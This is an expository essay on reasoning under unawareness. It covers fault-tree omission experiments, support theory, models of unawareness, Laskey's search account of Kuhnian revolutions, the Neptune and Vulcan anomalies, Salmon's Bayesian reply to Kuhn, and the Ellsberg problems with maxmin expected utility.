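A reasoner can try to account for events she has not imagined. Suppose she wants to know how likely a cure for Alzheimer's disease is in seventy years. She assumes that medicine will keep improving at about its present rate and arrives at a credence of 0.5. She may then remember that wars could halt research, or that computer simulations of whole brains could transform it. Other developments will not occur to her, but she can still ask whether unimagined developments would, on the whole, make a cure more or less likely, and adjust her credence to match.

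For example, she might think there is a 40% chance that something she hasn't imagined will decide the matter, and that the chance of a cure would then be 0.7. Her credence should then be 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.58. If she has no idea whether such developments would make a cure more or less likely, she stays at 0.5 but expects to change her mind a great deal. She might think it equally likely that in 35 years her credence will be 0.9 or 0.1. This is consistent with Bayesian reasoning because the average of her possible future credences is 0.5, the same as her credence now.

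The method works best when unimagined events usually push in one direction. Unexpected problems delay building projects far more often than unexpected luck speeds them up, so a builder can add time to the schedule without knowing what will go wrong. Past forecasts can also show how far to adjust. But there are few comparable forecasts for a cure seventy years away. If the reasoner cannot say whether 0.1 or 0.9 is the better figure for the unimagined cases, the same calculation gives anything from 0.34 to 0.66.

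With very small probabilities, the adjustment can matter more than the original calculation. Suppose an engineer lists the ways a reactor can fail and calculates a total risk of one in a million per year. She also thinks that there is one chance in a thousand that she has overlooked a fault serious enough to cause a failure with a probability of one in a hundred per year. That adds one in 100,000, ten times the risk from everything on her list. Her final answer depends almost entirely on a guess about what she left out, and even a good guess wouldn't tell her which part of the reactor to strengthen. (How much credence to keep for the unimagined is a question for later.)

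### What people leave out

People are bad at estimating how much they have left out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this with a diagram of reasons a car might not start. The full diagram had a category for all other problems and six main branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine, and mischief. The researchers asked students to imagine 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start, and to estimate how many delays each category caused.

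Some students saw a version with three of the branches missing. The instructions warned them that the categories listed probably didn't cover every possibility. If they had noticed what was missing, their estimate for "all other problems" would have risen by the amount that the first group gave to the missing branches. *Facts vs. Fears* reports the results:

| Who saw the shortened diagram | Branches removed | Average share given to "other" | Share it should have had |
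|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | starting, ignition, mischief | 14% | 47% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, engine | 23% | 61% |
| 16 mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 22% | 44% |

The students in the second row saw a diagram that omitted the battery, which the first group considered the most common cause. They assigned most of the missing probability to the remaining causes. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

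The mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, moved about 41% of the missing probability to "other", while the students who saw the same shortened diagram moved about 16%. That is a larger difference than Slovic and colleagues suggest when they describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. The result fits a later finding in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* that people who know more about a subject show less of this bias but still don't adjust enough.

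Forgetting is only one possible reason for the results. A student might also count a faulty ignition switch as a battery problem, or assume that whoever drew the diagram had included all the important causes. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested these explanations separately. They concluded that people's estimates go wrong mainly because people fail to think of the missing causes, and that ambiguous categories can make this worse.

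Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general explanation. People judge the probability of a description of an event, they argued, and different descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has a degree of support s(A), which reflects the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

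A description that lists specific possibilities usually has more support than a general one that covers the same possibilities. Suppose a student might major in any of four subjects, each with a support of 1. If people are asked how likely he is to major in economics, the alternative is "not economics", which covers the other three subjects and should have a support of 3. If people give it only half that, they put the probability of economics at 1 / (1 + 1.5) = 40%. When they are asked about each subject in turn, their answers add up to 160%.

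Doctors make the same mistake. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a patient with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The other half saw a list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. The longer list also cut the average estimate for gastroenteritis from 31% to 16%.

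However, people also discount unmentioned possibilities that they are unlikely to have forgotten. In another of these experiments, 52 doctors considered a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, leaving hospital but dying within a year, living for between one and ten years, or living longer. The average estimates added up to 164%. Every doctor knows that a patient might live for five years, so the cause was inattention to the other outcomes, not a missing hypothesis. When there were only two outcomes, survival or death in hospital, medical students' estimates added up to 99%.

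*Where Do Hypotheses Come From?* (Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman, 2017) explains such results by how people search for hypotheses. On this account, the mind starts with one hypothesis, considers another, and moves to it with a probability that depends on how well it compares. Comparing two hypotheses requires only their priors and likelihoods, so the reasoner never has to sum over all the hypotheses. After a very long search, the share of time spent on each hypothesis matches its posterior probability. But people stop early, and any hypothesis they haven't reached gets a probability of zero.

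On this account, the bias in the fault-tree results comes from where people start. Someone who begins with the battery tends to think next of similar causes, and may stop before she reaches the ignition. Stopping early is not enough to explain the results. A person who draws ten causes at random from the correct posterior will miss a cause with a 5% probability about 60% of the time, but others will draw it and overestimate its probability, so the average over many people will be correct. The fault-tree figures are also averages, and they are far too low.

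If someone lists typical examples of a category, the search for hypotheses starts among probable ones, and the category's estimated probability rises. If the examples are strange, the search starts among improbable ones and the estimate can fall, an effect that support theory does not allow for. Dasgupta and colleagues produced both effects in the same task by changing only the examples. Their experiments only partly confirmed their predictions about time pressure and mental load. Still, this is the best evidence that some errors of judgment come from approximate Bayesian reasoning over too few hypotheses.

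### The logic of unawareness

The students in the fault-tree experiments knew about ignition systems but failed to think of them. Economists have also tried to describe someone who has never thought of a possibility, which they call *unawareness*. In *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics*, Svetlova and van Elst (2014) distinguish this from having a complete list of possibilities without knowing their probabilities. They note that many economists who wanted to allow for deeper uncertainty replaced the single prior with a set of priors but kept the list complete, so none of these models allows for a surprise that is not on the list.

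It is harder to model unawareness than it looks. In the standard model of knowledge, there is a set of possible states of the world, and an event is a collection of states. Someone knows an event if it happens in every state that she considers possible. In 1998 Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved that no model of this kind can represent unawareness. They assumed that a person who is unaware of an event meets three conditions:

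- She doesn't know that the event has happened, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
- She never knows that she is unaware of that particular event.
- She is also unaware of her own unawareness of it.

Suppose the gambler is unaware that the die could land on 7. By the last condition, she is also unaware of being unaware of this. The first condition then implies that she doesn't know the statement "she doesn't know that she is unaware of the 7". But by the middle condition, that statement is true in every state. In the standard model she knows every such statement, because whatever is true in every state is true in all the states she considers possible. So she cannot be unaware of the 7, or of anything else.

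Dropping the assumption that a gambler knows everything that is true in every state makes matters worse if she still knows whatever follows from what she knows. A statement that is true in every state follows from any other statement, so if she fails to know one because she has never heard of seven-sided dice, she cannot know anything at all.

The trouble comes from using one set of states for both the gambler and the economist who describes her. In every state, "the die can land on 7" is either true or false, so the gambler cannot reason about states without using an idea that she doesn't have. In 2006 Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper solved this by using several sets of states, some with richer descriptions than others. The gambler reasons with a set whose states mention only the numbers from 1 to 6. In these states, "the die can land on 7" is neither true nor false. In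 1988 Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern had instead kept a single set of states but given each person a list of the sentences she is aware of. She could know only sentences on that list.

These models distinguish unawareness from a credence of zero. Someone whose credence in the 7 is zero is certain that it won't come up, and would bet against it at any odds. The unaware gambler has no view about the 7, and nobody can find out which bets on it she would accept without telling her about it. Once she learns of the 7, she can give it a positive credence, which Bayes' rule would never allow if she had started at zero. But Bayes' rule only updates credences she already has, so her *awareness growth* needs a rule of its own.

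A person can also suspect that her list is incomplete without knowing what is missing. The conditions of Dekel and colleagues allow this, since they only rule out her knowing, of any particular event, that she is unaware of it. A model of this suspicion has to include the statement "there is something I am unaware of", and Halpern and Leandro Rêgo later developed logics that can express it. The gambler could then doubt that there are only six outcomes, and refuse to bet her house on it, before anyone has shown her a seven-sided die.

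## Can a finite search through hypotheses explain scientific revolutions?

Scientists have often lacked the true hypothesis and later found a better one, so the history of science shows how people behave when the true hypothesis is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* summarises the recurring cycle that Thomas Kuhn described. During *normal science*, the members of a field share a paradigm and use it to solve problems without seriously testing it. Problems that resist every attempt at a solution are called *anomalies*. A few anomalies cause little worry, but if they persist or accumulate, the field enters a *crisis* and its members begin to debate basic principles. A *revolution* occurs when they adopt a rival paradigm, and normal science then resumes within the new one.

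Scientific revolutions look unlike Bayesian reasoning. Scientists keep a theory long after evidence against it starts to accumulate and then change their minds quickly, whereas Bayes' rule shifts credence a little with each observation. On the most influential reading of Kuhn, scientists have no rational basis for choosing between paradigms, and institutional power, rhetoric or the retirement of older scientists decides which one wins. Kuhn spent much of his later career rejecting this reading. Another defence of the rationality of scientific revolutions is that we should expect a Bayesian who can consider only a few hypotheses at a time to change their mind slowly and then suddenly.

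### One model at a time

Laskey worked out this defence in 1992. Her reasoner has a finite collection of models, each with a prior, but can compute with only two of them at once. At each step she does the following:

1. She forecasts the next event with her current model.
2. She draws one alternative model at random.
3. Once she has seen the event, she multiplies each model's prior by the probability that the model gave to everything observed so far.
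4. If the alternative has the higher product, she switches to it. Otherwise she keeps her current model.

Bayes' rule would divide both products by the same total, so she can tell which model has the higher posterior without calculating either.

The procedure resembles Kuhn's cycle if she draws most models from near her current one. Searching nearby is sensible because models similar to one that fits well often fit well too. Most of her changes are therefore small improvements. If her theory is false, events it makes improbable will happen too often, and these are the anomalies. A hypothesis made up to explain them usually fails because its prior is so low. Eventually she draws a distant model that explains the anomalies, keeps most of the old successes and has a reasonable prior. She switches at once and starts improving the new model by searching near it. Laskey doesn't claim that this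 procedure is optimal or that people follow it.

Her main theorem assumes that one of the models is correct and that the search visits every model infinitely often. The current model's forecasts then converge, with probability one, to those of the correct model. This works because a full Bayesian's posteriors would settle down over time, so the models with the highest limiting posterior would eventually stay ahead of all the others. The next time the reasoner draws one of these leaders, she adopts it, and only another leader can replace it. All the leaders make the same forecasts in the limit.

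The search can be extremely inefficient and still satisfy the theorem. The chance of drawing the correct model may be tiny and may even shrink over time. If the draws are independent, a chance of 1/t at trial t is enough, because the expected number of correct draws grows without limit. A chance of 1/t² is too small, because the reasoner can then expect only about 1.6 correct draws in an infinite future, and most of these would come before she had much evidence. Laskey remarks that real forecasters cannot wait forever.

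### A small revolution

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The reasoner's current model gives heads a probability of 0.5, and a rival model gives it 0.7, but the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against the rival. Each toss raises the log odds in the rival's favour by an average of 0.082 nats, which is the KL divergence of the current model from the truth. Reaching even odds takes 6.9 nats, or about 84 tosses. The odds in the rival's favour rise tenfold about every 28 tosses.

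A full Bayesian considers both models from the start. The searcher has a 1 in 500 chance of drawing the rival at each toss. The table shows what happens if the tosses come out in their expected proportions and the searcher draws the rival after an average wait.

| Tosses | Full Bayesian's credence in 0.7 | Full Bayesian's forecast of heads | Searcher's forecast of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
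| 56 | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 84 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 112 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 140 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 584 | above 0.999 | 0.70 | changes from 0.50 to 0.70 |

(In practice, luck commonly moves the Bayesian's halfway point by 40 tosses or so.)

The searcher has about a 15% chance of drawing the rival in the first 84 tosses. If she does, she will usually reject it, correctly, given her evidence at that point. After that she would accept the rival if she drew it, but drawing it takes another 500 tosses on average. By then the evidence favours the rival by about 7 × 10^17 to 1, even allowing for its prior. One searcher in seven waits more than 1,000 tosses after she should have switched.

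Someone watching her would see her stubbornly hold one view for a long time and then suddenly change her mind. The last toss before the change is no more informative than the one before it, and all that has changed is which hypothesis she has considered.

The delay leaves the searcher about 48 nats behind the rival when she switches, and she would be further behind if the search took longer. A full Bayesian can never fall more than about 6.9 nats behind, because there is a limit to how far any Bayesian can fall behind a hypothesis in her set. The searcher has no such guarantee.

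Her conversion is sudden only because the collection contains no intermediate hypotheses. If it also included 0.55, 0.6 and 0.65, with reasonable priors, she could move gradually from 0.5 to 0.7 without a revolution. A revolution therefore requires a better theory that is far from the current one, and no theory in between that improves on the current one. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin objected to Kuhn that ordinary science is full of smaller shifts that differ from revolutions only in degree. Laskey's model fits Toulmin's view, since the same rule governs every change, and she notes that it applies to simple models of stock prices as well as to grand theories.

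The example lacks a crisis. After 200 tosses the searcher will typically have seen 140 heads. A fair coin produces that many less than once in ten million runs, but the procedure doesn't respond to this. Laskey's theorem allows a response, because the chance of drawing each model may depend on past results. If the searcher reacted to the 140 heads by drawing distant models ten times as often, she would switch around toss 250. Laskey says good short-run forecasts depend on diagnostics of this kind, but her paper doesn't supply them. The economist Pietro Ortoleva later proposed one possible trigger, a rule under which the reasoner reconsiders her prior when something sufficiently improbable happens.

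### Searchers who forget

Laskey's procedure is impractical because whenever the reasoner draws a model, she has to calculate the probability it gives to everything she has ever observed. Few scientists could do that for a new theory, so Laskey also studied a reasoner who forgets. She keeps the alternative for a trial period of fixed length, compares the two models on the observations from that period alone, multiplies by the original priors and then starts again.

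She never settles on one model, because there is always some chance that an unlucky period will make a worse model look better. Suppose the periods last 50 tosses. The 0.7 model needs at least 39 heads to overcome its low prior, and even a coin with that bias produces that many only 14% of the time. So if she has adopted the true model and then draws 0.5 as the challenger, she has an 86% chance of going back to 0.5. With periods of 200 tosses, that falls to about 4%, and with 500 it happens about once in 20,000 comparisons. But longer periods leave her stuck with a bad model for longer. Laskey suggests starting with short periods and gradually lengthening them.

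All this assumes that one of the models is true. If none is, the searcher with a full memory settles on the model with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, as a full Bayesian does under Berk's theorem. Along the way, though, the Bayesian can forecast with a mixture of models and the searcher can't. Her revolutions replace false theories with less false ones, and she has no way to know whether a better one remains. (The economist Cuimin Ba has studied which wrong models can survive challenges from rivals indefinitely.)

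### Rebuilding the ship at sea

Some evidence suggests that people do hold one hypothesis at a time. In *Formalizing Neurath's Ship*, Bramley, Dayan and colleagues (2016) studied how people work out which parts of a system influence which others. Participants could fix some parts on or off, watch what the rest did, and report a causal diagram. In earlier experiments, people's diagrams had been much "stickier" than a Bayesian's. People tended to keep the same diagram, or a similar one, after the evidence had begun to favour another. When they changed it, they fitted it to the latest test and neglected the earlier ones.

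The researchers took their title from the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared theorists to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, one beam at a time, while the rest keeps them afloat. In their model, a learner holds a single diagram and changes it locally, such as by adding, removing or reversing an arrow. Across three experiments, this model had the best overall fit and did much better than ideal Bayesian learning. However, participants varied a lot, and a strong competitor was a cruder rule in which people draw an arrow from whatever they switched on to whatever came on as a result.

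These results support Laskey's assumption of a single current model, at least for small puzzles. They give less support to her account of revolutions, because Neurath's ship describes gradual change. The participants could also have drawn the correct diagram at any time, so they never lacked the concepts to state it.

A paradigm can make a hypothesis impossible to state. One way to define this precisely is to narrow Solomonoff induction by treating a paradigm as a computer that accepts only certain kinds of description, together with a prior over those descriptions. In Newtonian astronomy, a description might list the masses, positions and velocities of the bodies in the solar system, and the computer would work out where each one appears in the sky. This computer could not accept a description of curved spacetime. An anomaly is then an observation that has a very low probability when averaged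 over all the paradigm's descriptions.

On this definition, a paradigm makes scientists' search feasible but leaves them unable to consider anything outside it. The definition also gives a score for comparing paradigms, equal to a paradigm's prior multiplied by the probability it gives to all the observations. If the observations are strings of zeros and ones, a paradigm that makes no prediction about some digits gives each of them a probability of one half. Predicting more digits therefore raises the score only if the predictions are better than coin tosses. The score still requires a prior for the paradigm itself. A broader paradigm could supply one, but that paradigm would need a prior too.

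### Revolutions without a missing hypothesis

Henderson, Goodman and colleagues (2010), in *The Structure and Dynamics of Scientific Theories*, explain changes of paradigm with a *hierarchical* Bayesian model. In their model, general theories sit above specific ones, and each general theory F gives a prior P(T | F) to every specific theory T that it allows. The general theory makes no forecasts itself. Its posterior depends on how well the specific theories under it forecast:

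P(F | data) ∝ P(F) × [sum over every T of P(data | T) × P(T | F)]

For example, suppose that on one general theory all coins are fair, and on another a coin may have any bias, with every bias equally likely. The two theories have equal priors. If a coin lands heads 7 times in 10, the odds favor the first theory by 1.3 to 1, even though a bias of 0.7 fits the tosses better than a fair coin, because the second theory's probability is spread over many biases that fit badly. If the coin lands heads 70 times in 100, the odds favor the second theory by about 430 to 1. The reasoner has changed her general theory by ordinary Bayesian reasoning, using only hypotheses she had from the start.

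The evidence can also settle the general theory before it settles any specific one. Henderson and colleagues describe a computer simulation with 16 variables, some diseases and others symptoms. After only 20 examples, the program assigned most of its credence to the correct general theory, that diseases cause symptoms, although it had not yet identified which disease caused which symptom. Likewise, scientists can reasonably trust a paradigm while doubting every specific theory within it.

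Their model can even handle theories that nobody has written down. Suppose the general theory says that behaviours cause diseases and diseases cause symptoms. If factory work is correlated with chest pain, and no known disease can link the two without contradicting other observations, the reasoner should add a new disease. She doesn't need to have listed it beforehand, because the general theory contains the rules for building it and setting its prior.

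But the hierarchy stays fixed. Henderson and colleagues say they can explain only what the philosopher John Earman calls *weak* revolutions, in which the new theory was already in the space of possible theories, though nobody had stated it. In a *strong* revolution, the new theory is a completely new possibility. They doubt that purely strong revolutions are common, because historians usually find that the earlier framework guided the new one.

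The hierarchy also doesn't explain why a revolution would be late or sudden, since a full Bayesian would shift belief between general theories as smoothly as between possible biases of a coin. For large problems, though, Henderson and colleagues recommend the same kind of search that Dasgupta and colleagues used to model how people find hypotheses. This search is similar to Laskey's, but it sometimes accepts a worse hypothesis. The hierarchy explains why changing paradigms can be rational, and the search explains why the change is late and sudden.

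Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, explains stubbornness with *auxiliary hypotheses*, the extra assumptions that connect a theory to what people observe. A failed prediction shows only that the theory h and the auxiliary a are not both true. If that is all it shows, a formula due to the philosopher Michael Strevens gives the credence that the theory should then have:

P(h | d) = P(h) × [1 − P(a | h)] / [1 − P(a | h) × P(h)]

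Suppose an astronomer has a credence of 0.99 in Newton's theory and 0.5 in the auxiliary hypothesis that there are no unknown planets, and treats the two as independent. If a prediction based on both fails, her credence in Newton's theory drops only to 0.98, while her credence in the auxiliary drops to 0.01. She has kept her theory despite the contrary evidence by following Bayes' rule. If her initial credence in the auxiliary had been 0.999, her credence in Newton's theory would have dropped to 0.09.

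The verdict here depends entirely on the numbers, so someone who chooses them after the event can justify almost any verdict. *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (2021) makes a related objection, that Bayesian accounts of such episodes reconstruct the problem of where to put the blame without solving it. The formula also assumes that every remaining option fits the failed prediction perfectly. Gershman argues that this assumption suits everyday thinking, because people expect events to have few causes with reliable effects. He leaves open whether people are rational in this way.

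### Neptune and Vulcan

Two anomalies in the solar system make a good test, because the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier treated them in the same way and was right only once. By the mid-1840s, Uranus was almost two arcminutes (a thirtieth of a degree) from the position predicted by Newton's theory. Le Verrier and John Couch Adams in England independently calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the discrepancy. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of Le Verrier's position.

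Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, moves slowly around the Sun. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 530 arcseconds of this motion per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In 1859 Le Verrier reported an excess of 38 arcseconds, which Simon Newcomb revised to 43 in 1882. Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit, and the supposed planet became known as Vulcan. Several observers reported seeing it, two of them during the solar eclipse of 1878, but nobody could confirm the sightings. As Gershman notes, Le Verrier died convinced that Vulcan existed. In November 1915 Albert Einstein derived the 43 arcseconds from general relativity without adjusting anything to fit.

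Auxiliary hypotheses explain the first response to both anomalies. The discovery of Neptune had also given astronomers good reason to expect unseen planets, so Le Verrier's reasoning about Vulcan was about as sound as his reasoning about Neptune, and searching for Vulcan was worthwhile.

The following decades are harder to explain. The astronomer's credence in Newton was 0.98 after the anomaly, and nearly all of it depended on an unseen planet. If each search had a 90% chance of finding the planet if it existed, her credence in Newton should fall to 0.83 after one failed search, 0.33 after two and 0.05 after three. Real astronomers never came close to abandoning Newton in this way, partly because the searches were less reliable than this and partly because the unseen matter might have been dust, which would be harder to find than a planet.

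The missing hypothesis supplies a third reason. The calculation assumes that if Newton was wrong, an excess of 43 arcseconds was certain. But before 1915, "Newton is wrong" was just a catch-all that covered any number of unknown theories, most of which would have predicted something else. If the catch-all gives the anomaly a probability of 1 in 1,000, her credence in Newton after three failed searches is still 0.98. General relativity gave the anomaly a probability close to one. With a prior of only 1 in 1,000, it would have been about twice as probable as Newton's theory after three failed searches, on Mercury's orbit alone. (This treats the excess as news, although it was 56 years old by then, which raises the problem of old evidence.)

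So the missing hypothesis can explain both why astronomers kept Newton's theory for so long and why general relativity could displace it quickly. However, astronomers did have other theories of gravity to consider, so the explanation can only be that they lacked a good one. In 1894 Asaph Hall proposed that gravity weakens with distance to the power of 2.00000016 instead of 2, which fits Mercury's orbit. Laskey expects hypotheses made up to fit an anomaly, like this one, to fail, and within about a decade studies of the Moon's motion had ruled Hall's out.

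In the hierarchical model, Neptune and Vulcan resemble new diseases, since Newton's theory contains the rules for adding a planet. But an astronomer in 1846 could not have stated general relativity, so it comes close to being a strong revolution. Still, Einstein required his theory to agree with Newton's where gravity is weak and objects move slowly, which supports Henderson and colleagues' point about earlier frameworks.

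The search model gets the timing roughly right, but random drawing is a poor description of what Einstein did. He spent about eight years trying to reconcile gravity with special relativity, and used Mercury as one of his checks. His draft theory of 1913 gave an excess of only 18 arcseconds, but that result didn't lead him to abandon it. Laskey's model describes when a reasoner will accept a better hypothesis once she has it. Einstein's achievement was to produce one, which the model treats as a random draw.

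### Could the two sides compare their theories?

Laskey's searcher compares two models by the probabilities they gave to the same events. Kuhn doubted that rival scientists can always do this, because what people observe depends partly on what they already believe. In Kuhn's example, quoted by Gershman, a student looking at a contour map sees lines on paper, while a cartographer sees a terrain. When Galileo reported mountains on the Moon, critics questioned the telescope itself, since few instruments were good enough to show the mountains and no accepted theory explained how telescopes worked.

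Gershman treats the reliability of the telescope as another auxiliary hypothesis. This works if both sides can agree on a more basic description, such as the pattern of light in the eyepiece. They could agree in Mercury's case, even though the anomaly depended heavily on the old theory. The 43 arcseconds remained after a long Newtonian calculation, but Einstein could use the figure because the two theories agree almost exactly about how the other planets pull on Mercury. Rival theories are not guaranteed to always overlap in this way.

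Kuhn's best-known objection is that paradigms are *incommensurable*, meaning they lack a common measure. The strongest form of this objection holds that supporters of different paradigms can't understand each other, which is hard to believe of physicists who learned Newton's theory before Einstein's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a moderate form, in which they understand each other but weigh the merits of a theory differently, and no neutral rule determines whose weights are right. One side may care most about accuracy and the other about scope. The new paradigm may also fail to solve some problems that the old one had solved.

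The score for restricted computers reduces each paradigm to a single number, but that number depends on the paradigms' priors and on which observations are included. The two sides may disagree about both, so the score may not give them a common measure. Enough evidence will overcome a disagreement about priors if both sides agree about what each theory predicts and what counts as evidence, but it will not settle a disagreement about which problems matter.

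Kuhn also thought that a community's verdict could be more rational than any member's. Laskey's account allows for this, because she offers a second interpretation in which each model belongs to a different person. The searcher has one adviser at a time and interviews others. Each adviser has kept track of how well his own model has done, so nobody has to recalculate its past performance.

A scientific revolution also happens faster when scientists share what they find. Suppose that 100 scientists study the biased coin and share their findings, and that each has an independent chance of 1 in 500 of drawing the rival at each toss. Once the evidence favours the rival, someone will draw it within about six tosses on average. The community will switch around toss 90, only slightly later than a full Bayesian would. If the scientists never talked to each other, about half of them would still hold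 the old model 350 tosses after the evidence began to favour the rival, and the revolution would look gradual from outside.

So limits on individual reasoning are not enough to explain a long delay in a large scientific community. The delay returns if all 100 scientists search the same neighbourhood of hypotheses, which normal science, as Kuhn describes it, encourages them to do. The Bayesian explanation of the delay therefore depends on his sociology.

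### Salmon's reply to Kuhn

In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, Wesley Salmon tried to show that Kuhn's account of how scientists choose theories is compatible with Bayes' rule. Kuhn had listed five criteria for a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Kuhn held that scientists can reasonably apply these criteria differently, and asked whether all rational scientists use the same Bayesian procedure and reach the same answer, or use different procedures and reach different answers. Salmon replied that they may use the same procedure and still disagree, because they put different priors and likelihoods into it.

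Simplicity and consistency affect the prior, which Salmon regards as a scientist's best estimate, from experience, of how often hypotheses of that kind succeed. He treats scope as how informative a theory is, which is separate from whether it is true. Accuracy can be partly a matter of convenience, since general relativity corrects the movement of the Earth's perihelion by only 3.8 arcseconds per century and astronomers can often avoid a lot of calculation by using Newton's theory.

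The catch-all causes more trouble. To calculate the posterior of a theory, a scientist needs the probability of the evidence if none of the known theories is true, and Salmon thinks that estimating this would mean guessing the future history of science. His solution is to compare two theories directly:

P(T₁ | e) / P(T₂ | e) = [P(T₁) / P(T₂)] × [P(e | T₁) / P(e | T₂)]

The catch-all cancels out of the comparison, which fits Kuhn's observation that scientists don't abandon a theory until they have another to replace it. Laskey's searcher makes the same comparison. If a theory accounts poorly for an observation, its supporters can add what Salmon calls a plausible scenario, such as an unseen planet. They must then defend the prior probability of the theory and the scenario together.

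Removing the catch-all has a drawback, as one of Salmon's own examples shows. In the 1830s the physicist David Brewster pointed out that some gases block light of one precise colour while they transmit light of almost the same colour. Neither the wave theory nor the particle theory of light could explain this. Scientists could use the ratio of the two theories' posteriors to tell which was more probable, but not to tell whether both were improbable. Salmon remarks that, with hindsight, the catch-all was looking very strong by then, but his formula gives a scientist no way to notice this at the time.

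It also doesn't say where the second theory comes from. Salmon (1990) recalls in *The Appraisal of Theories* that Kuhn's refusal to separate the discovery of theories from their justification shocked him so much that he put Kuhn's book down unfinished. His reply keeps the two separate and deals only with justification. But for a reasoner who lacks the true hypothesis, discovery affects justification, because how much credence her current theory deserves depends on what she has failed to think of.

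In *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*, Hartmann (2024) considers the suggestion that a new theory had always been part of the catch-all hypothesis. He finds this unsatisfactory because the catch-all may contain many other theories, and nobody had given the new one its own prior. Economists and philosophers have studied awareness growth, but he notes that nobody has yet applied their work to changes of scientific theory. He considers the Bayesian programme a success overall, but leaves this problem for another occasion.

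## Can limited computation explain ambiguity aversion?

No assignment of credences can justify the choices of people who avoid ambiguity when betting on Daniel Ellsberg's urns, so those choices need some explanation. These people are not missing a hypothesis, so if limited reasoning is responsible, their reasoning must be limited in some other way.

### Ellsberg's choices

In the simpler of Ellsberg's two problems, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Most people prefer the known urn when betting on red, and also when betting on black. Suppose someone with both preferences has credence p that a ball drawn from the unknown urn is red. The first preference implies that p is below 0.5. The second implies that 1 − p is below 0.5, and therefore that p is above 0.5, so no value of p fits both preferences.

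The other problem uses the urn with 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white. Most people choose to bet on red rather than black, and then choose "black or white" over "red or white". If R, B and W are a person's credences in the three colours, then

- the first choice implies that R > B
- the second implies that B + W > R + W, and therefore that B > R

The white balls add the same amount to both sides of the second comparison, so they should make no difference. This follows from what Savage called the *sure-thing principle*, that cases in which two acts have the same result should not affect the choice between them. Ellsberg's subjects violate this principle. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) describe ambiguity and ambiguity aversion as ubiquitous in the real world.

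In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that fits these choices, called *maxmin expected utility*. The reasoner has a set C of probabilities instead of a single one. She values an act f by its expected utility under whichever member of the set is worst for that act:

V(f) = [minimum over every p in C of (sum over every state s of p(s) × u(f(s)))]

Here f(s) is the outcome of the act in state s, and u is the utility of that outcome. She chooses the act with the highest V. Suppose utility is proportional to money, and a bet pays $100 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. She values this bet at $40, but she values a known even chance of $100 at $50. She also values a bet against the same event at $40, because she again uses the worst case.

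The table applies the rule to the urn with three colours, on the assumption that she allows for every possible composition.

| Winning colours | Lowest chance of winning | Average chance | Highest chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Black or white | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red or white | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

Someone who goes by the lowest chance makes both of the usual choices. Someone who goes by the average is indifferent both times.

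The average is easy to find. If all 21 compositions are equally likely, the expected number of black balls is 10. She hardly needs the calculation, because any reason to expect more black balls than white would equally be a reason to expect more white than black. In the two-urn problem, she can even remove the ambiguity by tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, as the decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1961. If the unknown urn has 80 red balls, her chance of winning is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and it is 0.5 for every other composition too.

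### Which other limit could be responsible?

One possibility is that people's credences are too imprecise to report. A person may be unable to say whether her credence in red is 0.45 or 0.55, and Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, survey models of beliefs that no single prior can express. But imprecision alone gives her no reason to avoid a bet, since the true figure could as easily be at the top of her range as at the bottom. She must also have a rule, such as maxmin, that favours the bottom. This explanation predicts that she will dislike the unknown urn but not a lottery with stated probabilities, however complicated, because nothing about such a lottery is vague. (Whether imprecise credences can be rational is a question for the next section.)

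Suspicion could also explain her choices. People who offer bets usually expect to win them, and may know something the other side doesn't. Suppose she thinks there is one chance in ten that the experimenter, having offered her a prize on black, has left out the black balls. Her credence in black is then 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.30, so she prefers red. If she likewise suspects that he leaves out the white balls when he offers "red or white", her credence in winning that bet is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.63, so she prefers "black or white" at 0.67. She makes both of Ellsberg's choices while following Bayes' rule. Her credence in black can differ between the two questions because she thinks the questions affect how he fills the urn. If both questions are about the same urn, her reasoning fails, since an urn without black balls would make "red or white" certain to win.

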